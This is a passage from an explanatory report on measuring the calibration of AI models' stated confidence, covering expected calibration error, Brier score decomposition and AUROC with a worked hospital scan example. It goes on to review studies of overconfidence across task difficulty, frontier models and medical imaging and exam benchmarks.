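The hospital's system has an average confidence of 88.5% and an accuracy of 79.5%. Subtracting accuracy from confidence shows that it is overconfident by 9 percentage points. A negative result would mean it was underconfident.

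Because errors in opposite directions cancel out, a system that overstates its accuracy by ten points on half its cases and understates it by ten on the other half has an overconfidence of zero. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this cancellation between bands by ignoring the sign of each gap. If band *k* has *n<sub>k</sub>* cases, average confidence *p<sub>k</sub>* and accuracy *q<sub>k</sub>*, then

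$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert p_k-q_k\rvert$$

For the hospital, this is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.09, which equals the overconfidence because no band is underconfident.

### The Brier score and its three parts

In the same notation, the Brier score (lower is better) is:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A right answer given with 95% confidence adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. Over all 1,000 scans, the hospital's system scores 0.166.

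That number means little until it is split into parts. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation. In a band with confidence *p<sub>k</sub>* and accuracy *q<sub>k</sub>*, a share *q<sub>k</sub>* of the answers scores (*p<sub>k</sub>* − 1)² and the rest score *p<sub>k</sub>*². The average is therefore

$$q_k(p_k-1)^2+(1-q_k)p_k^2=(p_k-q_k)^2+q_k(1-q_k)$$

The first term on the right is the penalty for stating the wrong number, and it is zero only when confidence equals accuracy. The second term doesn't depend on the stated confidence. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that no system can improve its expected score by stating anything other than its true chance of being right.

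Adding up the bands and rearranging the second term splits the score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

If *a* is overall accuracy, the parts are

$$\text{reliability}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-q_k)^2,\qquad \text{resolution}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(q_k-a)^2,\qquad \text{uncertainty}=a(1-a)$$

Reliability, despite its name, measures miscalibration, so a low value is good. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the bands, and a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, and it is the score the system would get by stating that accuracy on every case. For the hospital:

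- **Reliability:** 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.3 × 0.10² + 0.1 × 0² = 0.0090
- **Resolution:** 0.6 × 0.055² + 0.3 × 0.045² + 0.1 × 0.195² = 0.0062
- **Uncertainty:** 0.795 × 0.205 = 0.1630

The total is 0.0090 − 0.0062 + 0.1630 = 0.1658. Taking the system's percentages at face value is therefore slightly worse than assuming its overall accuracy, 79.5%, for every scan, which would score 0.1630. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, calls a forecast useful only if its resolution is larger than its reliability term. The hospital's system fails that test because its resolution is 0.0062 and its reliability term is 0.0090.

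The difference is small enough to be chance. Miller compares two models on the same questions by taking the difference in score on each case and computing an interval for the average. Here this gives an average difference of 0.003, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.010. The hospital therefore can't conclude that the stated numbers are worse than a constant, but the test found no sign that they are better. Even so, more than half of the resolution comes from the 100 scans at 60%, so the confidence contains information that recalibration could make usable.

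A constant equal to the system's own accuracy is also a better benchmark than the one in *Confidence Bench*. ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare each model with a random guesser that always states 25% on their four-option questions and scores 0.1875. Five of their 15 models did worse than the guesser, including Claude Opus 4.1, with 0.191. But Opus 4.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, and always stating 67% would have scored about 0.220, so its stated confidence did contain information. Claude Sonnet 4 (0.251 against 0.244) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.367 against 0.247) did worse than their own constants. The best scores in the study, 0.103 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, were far below those models' constants.

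The split is exact only if every answer in a band has the same stated confidence. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that with wider bands, the three parts add up to the score the system would have had if it had stated the band's average confidence for every answer in it. If the hospital put its 85% and 95% answers into one band, the parts would add up to 0.168 instead of 0.166, because the merged band no longer reflects the difference in accuracy between the two groups. Chance differences between bands also slightly inflate the estimates of both miscalibration and resolution. Siegert's correction lowers both terms by less than 0.001 in the hospital's case but matters more when bands contain few answers.

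### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination only. It comes from pairing every right answer with every wrong one:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{\text{pairs where the right answer is higher}+\tfrac12\,\text{tied pairs}}{\text{right answers}\times\text{wrong answers}}$$

The hospital has 795 right answers and 205 wrong ones, which make 162,975 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 67,650 pairs, and the two tie in 65,175. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (67,650 + 32,587.5) / 162,975, or about 0.615, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.575 to 0.655. The system's confidence ranks its answers only slightly better than chance.

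Ties make up 40% of these pairs, so the result depends on how the software counts them. The formula printed by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense counts only pairs where the right answer has strictly higher confidence. This works when all scores are distinct, as token probabilities usually are. Applying it literally to the hospital's data gives 0.415, which would wrongly suggest that high confidence is a sign of error. Standard statistical software counts each tie as half, but a custom script may not.

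A high AUROC doesn't show that the percentages are right. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a conventional statistical model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, it separated malignant from benign tumours very well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. It would have worked well for ranking patients, but a doctor who relied on a fixed cut-off would have sent too few for major surgery. Their AUROC compares patients with and without cancer, whereas the hospital's compares right and wrong answers. A scan-labelling system can score well on one and poorly on the other, so a report has to state which AUROC it gives.

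### How the scores can mislead

**ECE depends on how the tester groups answers into confidence bands.** Suppose the 300 answers at 85% had been 95% accurate instead of 75%. With a separate band for each confidence value, ECE would still be 0.09, because the gaps would be just as large. With a single band from 80% to 100%, overconfident and underconfident answers would partly cancel out, and ECE would fall to 0.03.

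The choice of bands changes the ECE on real data too. On the same GPT-5.2 answers to general-knowledge questions, Dai and Wang got an ECE of 0.082 with ten bands of equal width and 0.051 with ten bands containing equal numbers of answers. With equal widths, the ECE rose to 0.095 for 15 bands and 0.102 for 20. Using equal numbers of answers doesn't fully solve the problem, because about four in ten of those answers had exactly the same confidence, and splitting identical values between bands requires an arbitrary rule.

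Using more bands also adds noise, which raises ECE. A perfectly calibrated system with the hospital's mix of confidence levels would still have an ECE of about 0.013 on 1,000 scans and about 0.04 on 100, so an ECE of 0.04 from a test that small is not evidence of miscalibration.

Calibration plots have the same weakness. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 86 rainfall forecasts for Niamey in Niger with 9, 10 and 11 bands, and the three plots looked very different. They propose an automatic method that starts with a separate band for each value and merges neighbours wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises, until no falls remain. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a related method, which picks the largest number of bands for which accuracy still rises steadily. Both methods assume that accuracy never falls as confidence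 rises. This is usually sensible, but it could hide a real fault, such as a system that is least accurate when it states 100% confidence.

Language models tend to repeat a few round numbers when they state their confidence, so it is often simpler to give each common value its own band, as in the hospital's table, and merge only the rare values. Michael and colleagues did this for only one value. They used ten ordinary bands and an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%, which separates a claim of certainty from a claim of 92%.

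**A constant guess can have a low ECE.** If the hospital's system had stated 79.5% on every scan, its ECE would have improved from 0.09 to zero, but its AUROC would have fallen from 0.615 to 0.5. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that uniformly high confidence also produces a deceptively low ECE on easy tasks. A system that is right 95% of the time and always states 99% has an ECE of 0.04.

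Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement, meaning how often a model gave the same answer over ten attempts, on 842 questions that had both measures. The models answered only 28% of these questions correctly.

| Signal | ECE (ten bands) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Agreement over ten attempts | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

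Stated confidence had half the expected calibration error (ECE) of agreement, but only because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy. After recalibration, it almost never rose above 50%. Agreement had twice the resolution and a clearly better Brier score, so someone choosing between the two by ECE alone would have picked the worse one for deciding which answers to check. The models were small, but the problem comes from ECE itself and could arise with any model.

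**Pooled results can hide differences between subgroups.** Michael and colleagues found that models were overconfident on average. The models were overconfident on logic problems and on spotting fabricated answers, but most were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. A correction based on the average would have made the underconfidence worse. A hospital could find similar differences between two scanners, or between children and adults. Van Calster and colleagues suggest separate calibration plots for important patient groups, and plot the ADNEX results separately for women before and after menopause.

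Pooling can also distort AUROC. If scans from one machine are easy and scans from another are hard, a system that states 95% for the first and 85% for the second will have an AUROC above 0.5 overall, even if its confidence can't separate right from wrong answers among the scans from either machine. Comparisons between methods have a similar problem when the methods cover different cases. In Ghosh and colleagues' pooled data, for example, stated confidence was available for 1,166 questions and agreement for 2,451, so they repeated the comparison on the 842 questions that had every signal.

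**Rare classes inflate accuracy.** If only 50 of 1,000 scans show a tumour, a system that always answers "no tumour, 95% confident" is right 95% of the time. Its overconfidence and expected calibration error (ECE) are both zero, but it misses every tumour.

The hospital's top band could easily contain a milder version of this. Suppose that 500 of the 600 answers at 95% were "no tumour", of which 460 were right, and 100 were "tumour", of which 50 were right, giving the 510 right answers in the table. The band as a whole is 85% accurate, but when a radiologist reads "tumour visible, 95% confident", the answer is right only half the time. The solution is to make a separate table for each label the system can give. The hospital should also count how many real tumours the system missed at high confidence, since these misses barely affect overall accuracy.

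**Repeated runs on one case are not independent.** Suppose the hospital had only 200 scans and ran each one five times. It could fill in the same table with the 1,000 answers, but the intervals would be far too narrow, because a system that misreads a scan once will probably misread it again.

A formula from survey research, quoted in *GYROval* (2026), shows how much information is lost. If each case contributes *m* answers, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same case, the variance is larger than it would be with independent answers by a factor of

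$$1+\rho\,(m-1)$$

With five runs and a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 4.2, so 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 240 separate scans. The interval for the top band would roughly double, from ±3 points to ±6. Miller found that the correct margin of error was three times the naive one in a real test where several questions shared the same reading passage.

The same applies to several images from one patient. The brain-scan audit by Sabbaghziarani and colleagues used 4,032 slices from 250 people, about 16 each. Even a modest correlation of 0.2 between slices from the same person would make them equivalent to only about 1,000 independent slices. The usual remedy is to resample whole patients when computing an interval. Software draws 250 patients at random from the 250, allowing repeats, takes all their slices, recalculates the score, and does this thousands of times. The interval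 spans the middle 95% of these scores. The free library *evalci* (2026) automates this procedure.

Repeating each case still shows how much the stated confidence varies from run to run, but this variation is only part of the uncertainty. The margins in *Confidence Bench*, such as 0.103 ± 0.006 for Claude Opus 4.6, describe the spread over three runs of the same 200 questions. They don't include the uncertainty from having only 200 questions, so small differences near the top of the ranking may not mean much, such as the one between Claude Opus 4.6 and the study's human volunteer, who scored 0.105.

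### What a sound report contains

The table of bands is the most valuable part of a report, because a reader can recompute overconfidence, ECE, the Brier score and AUROC from its counts. No summary score allows the reverse. A report of a confidence test should include:

- the model's exact version, the test dates, the full prompt, the confidence scale and the sampling settings
- where the cases came from, how the testers chose them, and how many separate patients or documents they represent
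- the reference standard, who applied it, and the result of a check on the marking
- the number of replies without a usable answer or confidence, and what the testers did with them
- the number of cases and right answers at each confidence level, with an interval for each accuracy and a calibration plot
- overconfidence, AUROC and the Brier score, each with an interval that allows for repeated runs or several images per patient
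- the Brier score of a constant set to the system's overall accuracy
- the band edges behind any ECE
- the same table for each type of answer and each important subgroup, even where the numbers are small

Van Calster and colleagues would add a measure of whether using the system leads to better decisions. They regard AUROC and calibration as essential but insufficient, because neither accounts for how much worse it is to miss a tumour than to raise a false alarm.

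## How task difficulty and choice of model change the result

The same model can be overconfident on one set of questions and underconfident on another, and difficulty explains much of the difference. As a task gets harder, accuracy usually falls faster than stated confidence. Models therefore tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists described this pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

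### How noise alone can produce it

Suppose half of a hospital's scans are easy, and its system labels 95% of them correctly. The other half are hard, and it gets 55% of them right. The system can't always tell the two apart. It mistakes a quarter of the hard scans for easy ones and a quarter of the easy scans for hard ones. Of the scans it takes to be easy, three quarters really are, so the right confidence to state for that group is

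$$0.75\times 0.95+0.25\times 0.55=0.85$$

The same sum for the scans it takes to be hard gives 0.65. A system that states 85% and 65% is perfectly calibrated on this hospital's scans, but sorting them by their real difficulty gives a different picture:

| Scans | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 80% | −15 points |
| Hard | 55% | 70% | +15 points |

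The effect appears only because the system's estimates of difficulty are imperfect, which is the explanation Michael and colleagues favour for both people and models. The system has no general tendency to overstate its confidence.

Choosing cases by the model's own confidence has a similar effect, because it favours cases where the stated confidence is too high. The model in Khaitan and colleagues' study chose its open problems this way, so selection probably accounts for part of its 51-point gap. It is unlikely to account for most of the gap, since the model solved two of the 42 problems with forecasts between 50% and 59%.

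### Six question sets and eleven models

The May 2026 study by Michael and colleagues is the broadest test of the effect. Confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79% across its six question sets, but results differed greatly between sets. The table shows the paper's results averaged over all eleven models.

| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
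| Law-school logic problems (LSAT-AR) | 59% | 84% | +25 points |
| Spotting fabricated answers (HaluEval) | 52% | 69% | +17 points |
| Predicting age at death (LifeEval) | 53% | 61% | +7 points |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| Reading comprehension (SAT-EN) | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 96% | 91% | −5 points |

Weighted by number of questions, these rows average about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. Both are lower than the headline figures, but the gap is still nine points. The HaluEval row needs careful interpretation because the models rated supplied answers, 52% of which were right, rather than answering the questions themselves.

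On the logic problems, difficulty depended on the model as well as the question. Four models (DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) solved 95% or more of them, and the other seven averaged 37%. Average stated confidence was 94% in the first group and 78% in the second, a gap of 16 points, compared with 59 points for accuracy. The o3 model was underconfident, since its stated confidence was 82% and its accuracy was 97%. A hospital that replaces its model may therefore find that its old correction for overconfidence lowers confidence that is already too low.

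### LifeEval

The question sets in the table differ in subject as well as difficulty, and either could affect confidence. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary only the difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model predicts the person's age at death and states how likely its prediction is to fall within a given margin of the truth. The margin is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and a wider margin makes the question easier.

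The true probability comes from life tables published by the US Social Security Administration, which list the chance of dying at each age. If the model predicts age *k* with a margin of *r* years, its chance of being right is

$$\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

where *S<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that the person lives to age *i*, and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that someone who reaches that age dies at it. This also avoids a common circularity. If researchers call a question hard because models got it wrong, hard questions will show overconfidence almost by definition.

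With the 1-year margin, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With the 20-year margin, stated confidence averaged 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 points between the two margins, but stated confidence rose by only 46.

Ten of the eleven models were similarly accurate, with 53% to 55% of their answers right, compared with an average of 57% for the best possible answers. The models differed in how closely their confidence followed the difficulty. The researchers measured this with a slope, which is 0 if confidence follows difficulty fully and about 1 if it ignores difficulty. The slope averaged 0.17 for the five models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.73 for the six chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 1.00, with an average confidence of 80%.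 Noise of the kind in the scan example can't fully explain that, because the margin is written in the question.

The correlation between stated confidence and true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables, but this doesn't explain their whole advantage. About 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong signs of memorisation, as did half of o3's. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost none, and on its 692 answers with no such signs, its slope was still better than GPT-4o's on 706 (0.18 against 0.60).

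### Would the 0.94 hold for professional work?

Reasoning also seems to help beyond LifeEval. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on general-knowledge questions, where their accuracy is similar. The reasoning models still expressed their confidence more accurately. However, a hospital should expect a correlation far below 0.94.

Part of the reason is that LifeEval compares confidence with a known probability, whereas a radiologist finds out only whether a label was right or wrong. In the scan example, even confidence scores that matched the exact probability of each label being correct would have a correlation of only 0.46 with the outcomes.

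A more important reason is that the difficulty of a LifeEval question is obvious. Predicting a death to within one year is clearly harder than to within twenty, but nothing on a scan shows that its tumour is easy to miss. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) asked models to rate the difficulty of graduate economics problems without solving them. The ratings identified the very hardest problems, but below that level they barely tracked how often the models succeeded. Adding a misleading detail did the most damage on problems the models had rated easy.

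On some judgements, a model's stated confidence does not help predict whether it is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could judge the age of a text's author. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers. Average confidence differed greatly and consistently between models, so a confidence score was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right. This is one narrow case study, but the task resembles expert work in that the clues are subtle and the difficulty is not apparent from the question.

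The reasoning models' advantage was also much smaller on some of the ordinary questions in Michael and colleagues' study. Their average ECE was 0.06 on science questions, against 0.07 for the chat models, and 0.14 on reading comprehension, against 0.15. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the reasoning models, stated 96% confidence in its HaluEval answers, but only 52% of them were right.

### Confidence Bench

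Confidence Bench (ffrench-Constant et al., July 2026) compares 15 frontier models by Brier score. A quarter of its questions are about physical scenes, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter are calculations in which a small slip gives a plausible wrong answer, and a third quarter require a specific word from a well-known book. The rest are "unknowable" without direct access to the facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

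The study reports that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6 tied on the Brier score at 0.103, where lower is better, and Claude was ahead only before rounding. Other figures support the claim better. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, and Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude. If each model had always stated a confidence equal to its own accuracy, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and Claude 0.182. Claude's actual score was 0.079 better than that baseline, about twice Gemini's improvement of 0.040. Claude also had a lower ECE, at 0.069 against 0.086, though that difference could be chance.

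In some model families, newer versions did better. Anthropic's Opus models improved from 0.191 (version 4.1) to 0.149 (4.5) and 0.103 (4.6), and its smaller Sonnet models from 0.251 to 0.145 over three versions. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, despite being newer than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.227. More reasoning helped GPT-5 only up to the standard setting, with scores of 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high.

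The unknowable questions reversed the hard-easy effect. Models usually stated 25% confidence, the chance of a random guess among four options, but were right more often. These questions are obviously hard, so the result fits the idea that overconfidence is worst when difficulty is hidden.

### The leading models of late 2026

Desai and colleagues' authorship test is one of the few that include the leading models of November 2026. Identifying the author of an anonymous text is very hard, so the hard-easy effect predicts overconfidence throughout.

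| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Wrong with 80% confidence or more, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27.0% | 17.5% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.7% | 23.0% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 22.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% | 43% | 5.1% |

Claude Fable 5.2 was underconfident by almost ten points. The Gemini and GPT models were mildly overconfident, and only DeepSeek's confidence was far from its accuracy. Leading models can evidently lower their confidence a lot when a task is plainly difficult, but they do less well on some other tasks. In October 2026, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* found that GPT-6 Sol was overconfident by 16 points and GPT-6 Luna by 18. On one type of fabrication, Luna was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 55% to 95%.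 The five main models' average overconfidence on that type was among their lowest, so a particular model can be badly overconfident even on a task where most models are not.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, allows a comparison across many more models. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, as of November 2026, lists 22 models with accuracy below 10%, and their calibration errors were between 69 and 89 points. (This measure resembles ECE but gives extra weight to large gaps.) The most accurate model got 55% right, with an error of 39 points. Higher accuracy went with better calibration, as the hard-easy effect predicts, but two models with almost the same accuracy, about 46%, had errors of 20 and 51 points. These errors also overstate how poorly calibrated models are in ordinary work, because a question could enter the exam only if several leading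 models got it wrong, which favours questions that look easier than they are.

Other comparisons from autumn 2026 also show large differences between models:

- *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested eight models on university-level questions with images. All were overconfident. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, with a gap of 10 points, and the largest gap was 60.
- In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the ECE of stated confidence was 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.076 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.117 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their AUROCs were much closer, at 0.85, 0.81 and 0.79. A user with enough known outcomes to recalibrate would therefore gain less from choosing between these models than the ECEs suggest.

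Recent Claude models do well in several of these tests, but the results for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3 show that not all Claude models do. Training a model to be calibrated doesn't reliably remove the hard-easy effect. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a model trained with rewards for calibrated confidence. The model was still overconfident by 52 points on a set of factual questions and by 29 on reasoning problems, yet underconfident on easier maths.

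### Moving to a harder caseload

Suppose the hospital's radiologists start labelling the easy scans themselves and give the system only the hard ones. The system still mistakes a quarter of these for easy scans and states 85% confidence on them. It states 65% on the rest, but it is now right on only 55% of each group. It is therefore overconfident on the hard scans, and its confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. Recalibrating on the old mix of scans would not have prevented this, because the system's confidence was already perfectly calibrated on that mix.

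With other confidence scores too, a cut-off chosen on easy questions can let through too many errors on harder ones. *SCOPE* (2026) set a cut-off for model judges that should have kept errors among accepted answers to 10%. When the cut-off came from an easier benchmark, errors on harder ones reached up to 20%. The limit held when the benchmarks were similarly difficult. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found an error rate of 23% on hard questions with a cut-off chosen on easy ones. A cut-off chosen on hard questions rejected every answer to the easy ones, although accepting them all would have produced under 1% errors.

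Rules for correcting a model's confidence don't always carry over to tasks of a different difficulty. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a rule fitted on easy school maths improved calibration on a harder version, but a rule fitted on the harder version usually made calibration on the easy one worse. The paper recommends matching the calibration data to both the model and the difficulty of the tasks it will be used for.

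General benchmarks rarely provide that match, and *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) points out that easy subjects with high accuracy can dominate their pooled scores. Models can also be highly confident when they answer professional questions incorrectly. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), GPT-6 Sol had at least 90% confidence in 180 of its 237 wrong answers to medical questions. Difficulty also varies within a profession, for instance between medical specialties, and the best model for text coding may not be the best for other kinds of work.

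A hospital can prepare for a change in caseload by testing easier and harder scans separately. It should sort them by something it knows before the system answers, such as image quality or the reason for the referral. If accuracy at 85% confidence differs widely between the two groups, it should not rely on a single cut-off, and it should repeat the test whenever the mix of scans changes.

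## Medical diagnosis and clinical questions

Medical exam questions are the easiest way to test a model's confidence on clinical matters, because they come with an answer key. Tests on scans, photographs and written explanations are closer to clinical work, but researchers have to build the reference standard from biopsies, specialist readings or a panel's verdict. In some of these tests stated confidence was useless as a guide to accuracy, but in one, researchers could use it to identify nearly all the errors.

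### Exam questions

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on licensing-exam questions from five specialties. They had GPT-4 rephrase each of 655 questions twice, for a total of 1,965, but these provide much less independent information than 1,965 separate questions would. Each model stated its confidence by dividing 100% among the four answer options.

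Average confidence was 76.1% on right answers and 74.4% on wrong ones. GPT-4o averaged 64.4% when right and 59.0% when wrong. Omar and colleagues call this 5.4-point gap the largest, although their table gives 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B. Both gaps are small compared with the spread of confidence within each group of answers (about 15 points for GPT-4o and 23 for Llama-3-70B), so confidence scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

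The less accurate models also tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B got 46% of the questions right with an average confidence of 76%, while GPT-4o got 74% right with an average confidence of 63%. A user who asked both models and trusted the more confident one would often have picked the worse answer.

Newer models did better on average calibration. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave each of six models 2,000 undergraduate-level multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. They first had the model answer in the role of an experienced physician. In a second prompt, they showed it the question and its answer and asked it to rate its "uncertainty" from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain"). This wording is confusing because a high "uncertainty" rating means the model is sure,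 but the results suggest that the models mostly interpreted it as intended.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if it had always stated 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

The last column is each model's error rate, which is how overconfident the model would be if it always stated 100% confidence. Gemini 2.5's ECE is almost the same as its error rate, and Boie and colleagues describe the model as overconfident. Its average confidence was therefore probably close to 100%, which means it could have marked very few answers as doubtful.

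Claude Sonnet 4.5's ECE was about half its error rate. It may have given lower confidence to the answers it was likely to get wrong, or it may have stated a slightly lower number for every answer. ECE and accuracy alone don't show which. Boie and colleagues plot each model's confidence separately for right and wrong answers in a supplement, but their article gives no AUROC or other measure of how well confidence separates the two. A doctor would need such a measure before using Claude's confidence to decide which answers to check.

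Calibration also differed between specialties. Averaged over the six models, ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. With only 100 questions per specialty, chance would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of roughly 0.02 to 0.04, so the models may have been almost perfectly calibrated on skin disease. Picking the best and worst of 20 specialties also exaggerates the range somewhat.

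Boie and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that reference answers in preventive medicine may be more ambiguous, which could make the models look more overconfident than they are. A hospital that wants to use a general medical assistant should still check it separately in each specialty.

### Does an ECE of 0.10 mean one confident error in ten?

A system that states 90% confidence on every answer and is always right has an ECE of 0.10. Boie and colleagues' claim that an ECE of 0.10 translates into "confidently wrong" recommendations in at least one in ten decisions therefore does not hold in general.

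Part of the claim holds if a system with an ECE of 0.10 is overconfident in every band. Its accuracy is then 10 percentage points below its average confidence. Since average confidence can't exceed 100%, accuracy can't exceed 90%, and at least one answer in ten must be wrong. But the system need not have stated high confidence in those answers. A system that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right half the time also has an ECE of 0.10, and users can see from the low stated confidence that any of its answers could be wrong.

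A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't rule out confident errors. A system that is right 90% of the time and states 90% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero, but it makes all its errors at 90% confidence. A hospital has to count a system's confident errors directly.

### Confidence that barely responds to the image

In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026) tested whether three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, could find wrist fractures in children. They used 2,298 X-rays from 1,000 patients, half of whom had a fracture according to expert radiologists. They left out images with casts, metal implants or a note that the diagnosis was uncertain, which should have made the task easier. In August and September 2025, they showed each model one X-ray at a time and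 asked for a yes-or-no answer with a confidence from 0 to 100.

The models got between 49.5% and 54.6% of patients right, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. An older kind of image-recognition network, which the researchers had trained on other patients from the same collection, got 82% right. The models' confidence was no more informative than their answers:

| Model | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
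|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.1 | 65.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.0 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Gemini stated a confidence of exactly 90 on 99.4% of the images. A hospital could have discovered this in an afternoon, without knowing the diagnoses, by running the model on some scans and looking at its stated confidences.

GPT-4o had a different problem. It usually gave high numbers with "yes" and low numbers with "no", as though it had been asked how likely a fracture was. A reply of "no, 10" would then mean that a fracture was unlikely, but software would record it as a "no" with very low confidence. Any yes-or-no prompt can cause this confusion, so testers should check that a model's "no" answers on obviously normal scans have high confidence.

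The misreading also affects the study's AUROCs, which were 0.493 for GPT-4o, 0.488 for Claude and 0.518 for Gemini. These measure how well a combined score separated fractures from healthy wrists, rather than how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, as is usual. The score was the stated confidence after a "yes" and 100 minus the confidence after a "no", which would turn GPT-4o's "no, 10" into a 90% chance of a fracture. A better conversion probably wouldn't have helped much, because GPT-4o reported a fracture in 85% of the children who had one and 86% of those who didn't.

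Models built for medicine can have the same weakness. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested MedGemma, Google's open-weight medical model, on several sets of questions about medical images. The model's confidence was high on every set, whether or not it got most of the questions right. Some adjustment methods brought its confidence close to its average accuracy on a set, which gave a low ECE, but its confidence was still about the same for right and wrong answers.

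### Hard cases and the option to say "I don't know"

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) introduced the first version of a test built from cases that radiologists find difficult. The best model diagnosed 30% of the 50 cases correctly, and radiologists diagnosed 83%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google's new model scored 51% and radiologists in training scored 45%. Gemini averaged 57% over three runs through its programming interface with more reasoning.

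Those results covered accuracy only. In July 2026, the same group at India's Ashoka University released RadLE 2.0, which has 200 cases and also scores confidence. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

Suvrankar Datta, who leads the project, explained the scoring in an interview with the medical broadcaster ReachMD. Each answer has a confidence rating from 0 (a guess) to 4 (very sure). A right answer earns that many points, a wrong answer loses that many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The published totals have a maximum of 2,000 points over 200 cases, so a right answer at full confidence must be worth ten points in them, and each step of confidence is presumably worth 2.5.

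This rule penalises confident errors, but it doesn't reward calibration in the way the Brier score does. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *c*, the expected score is

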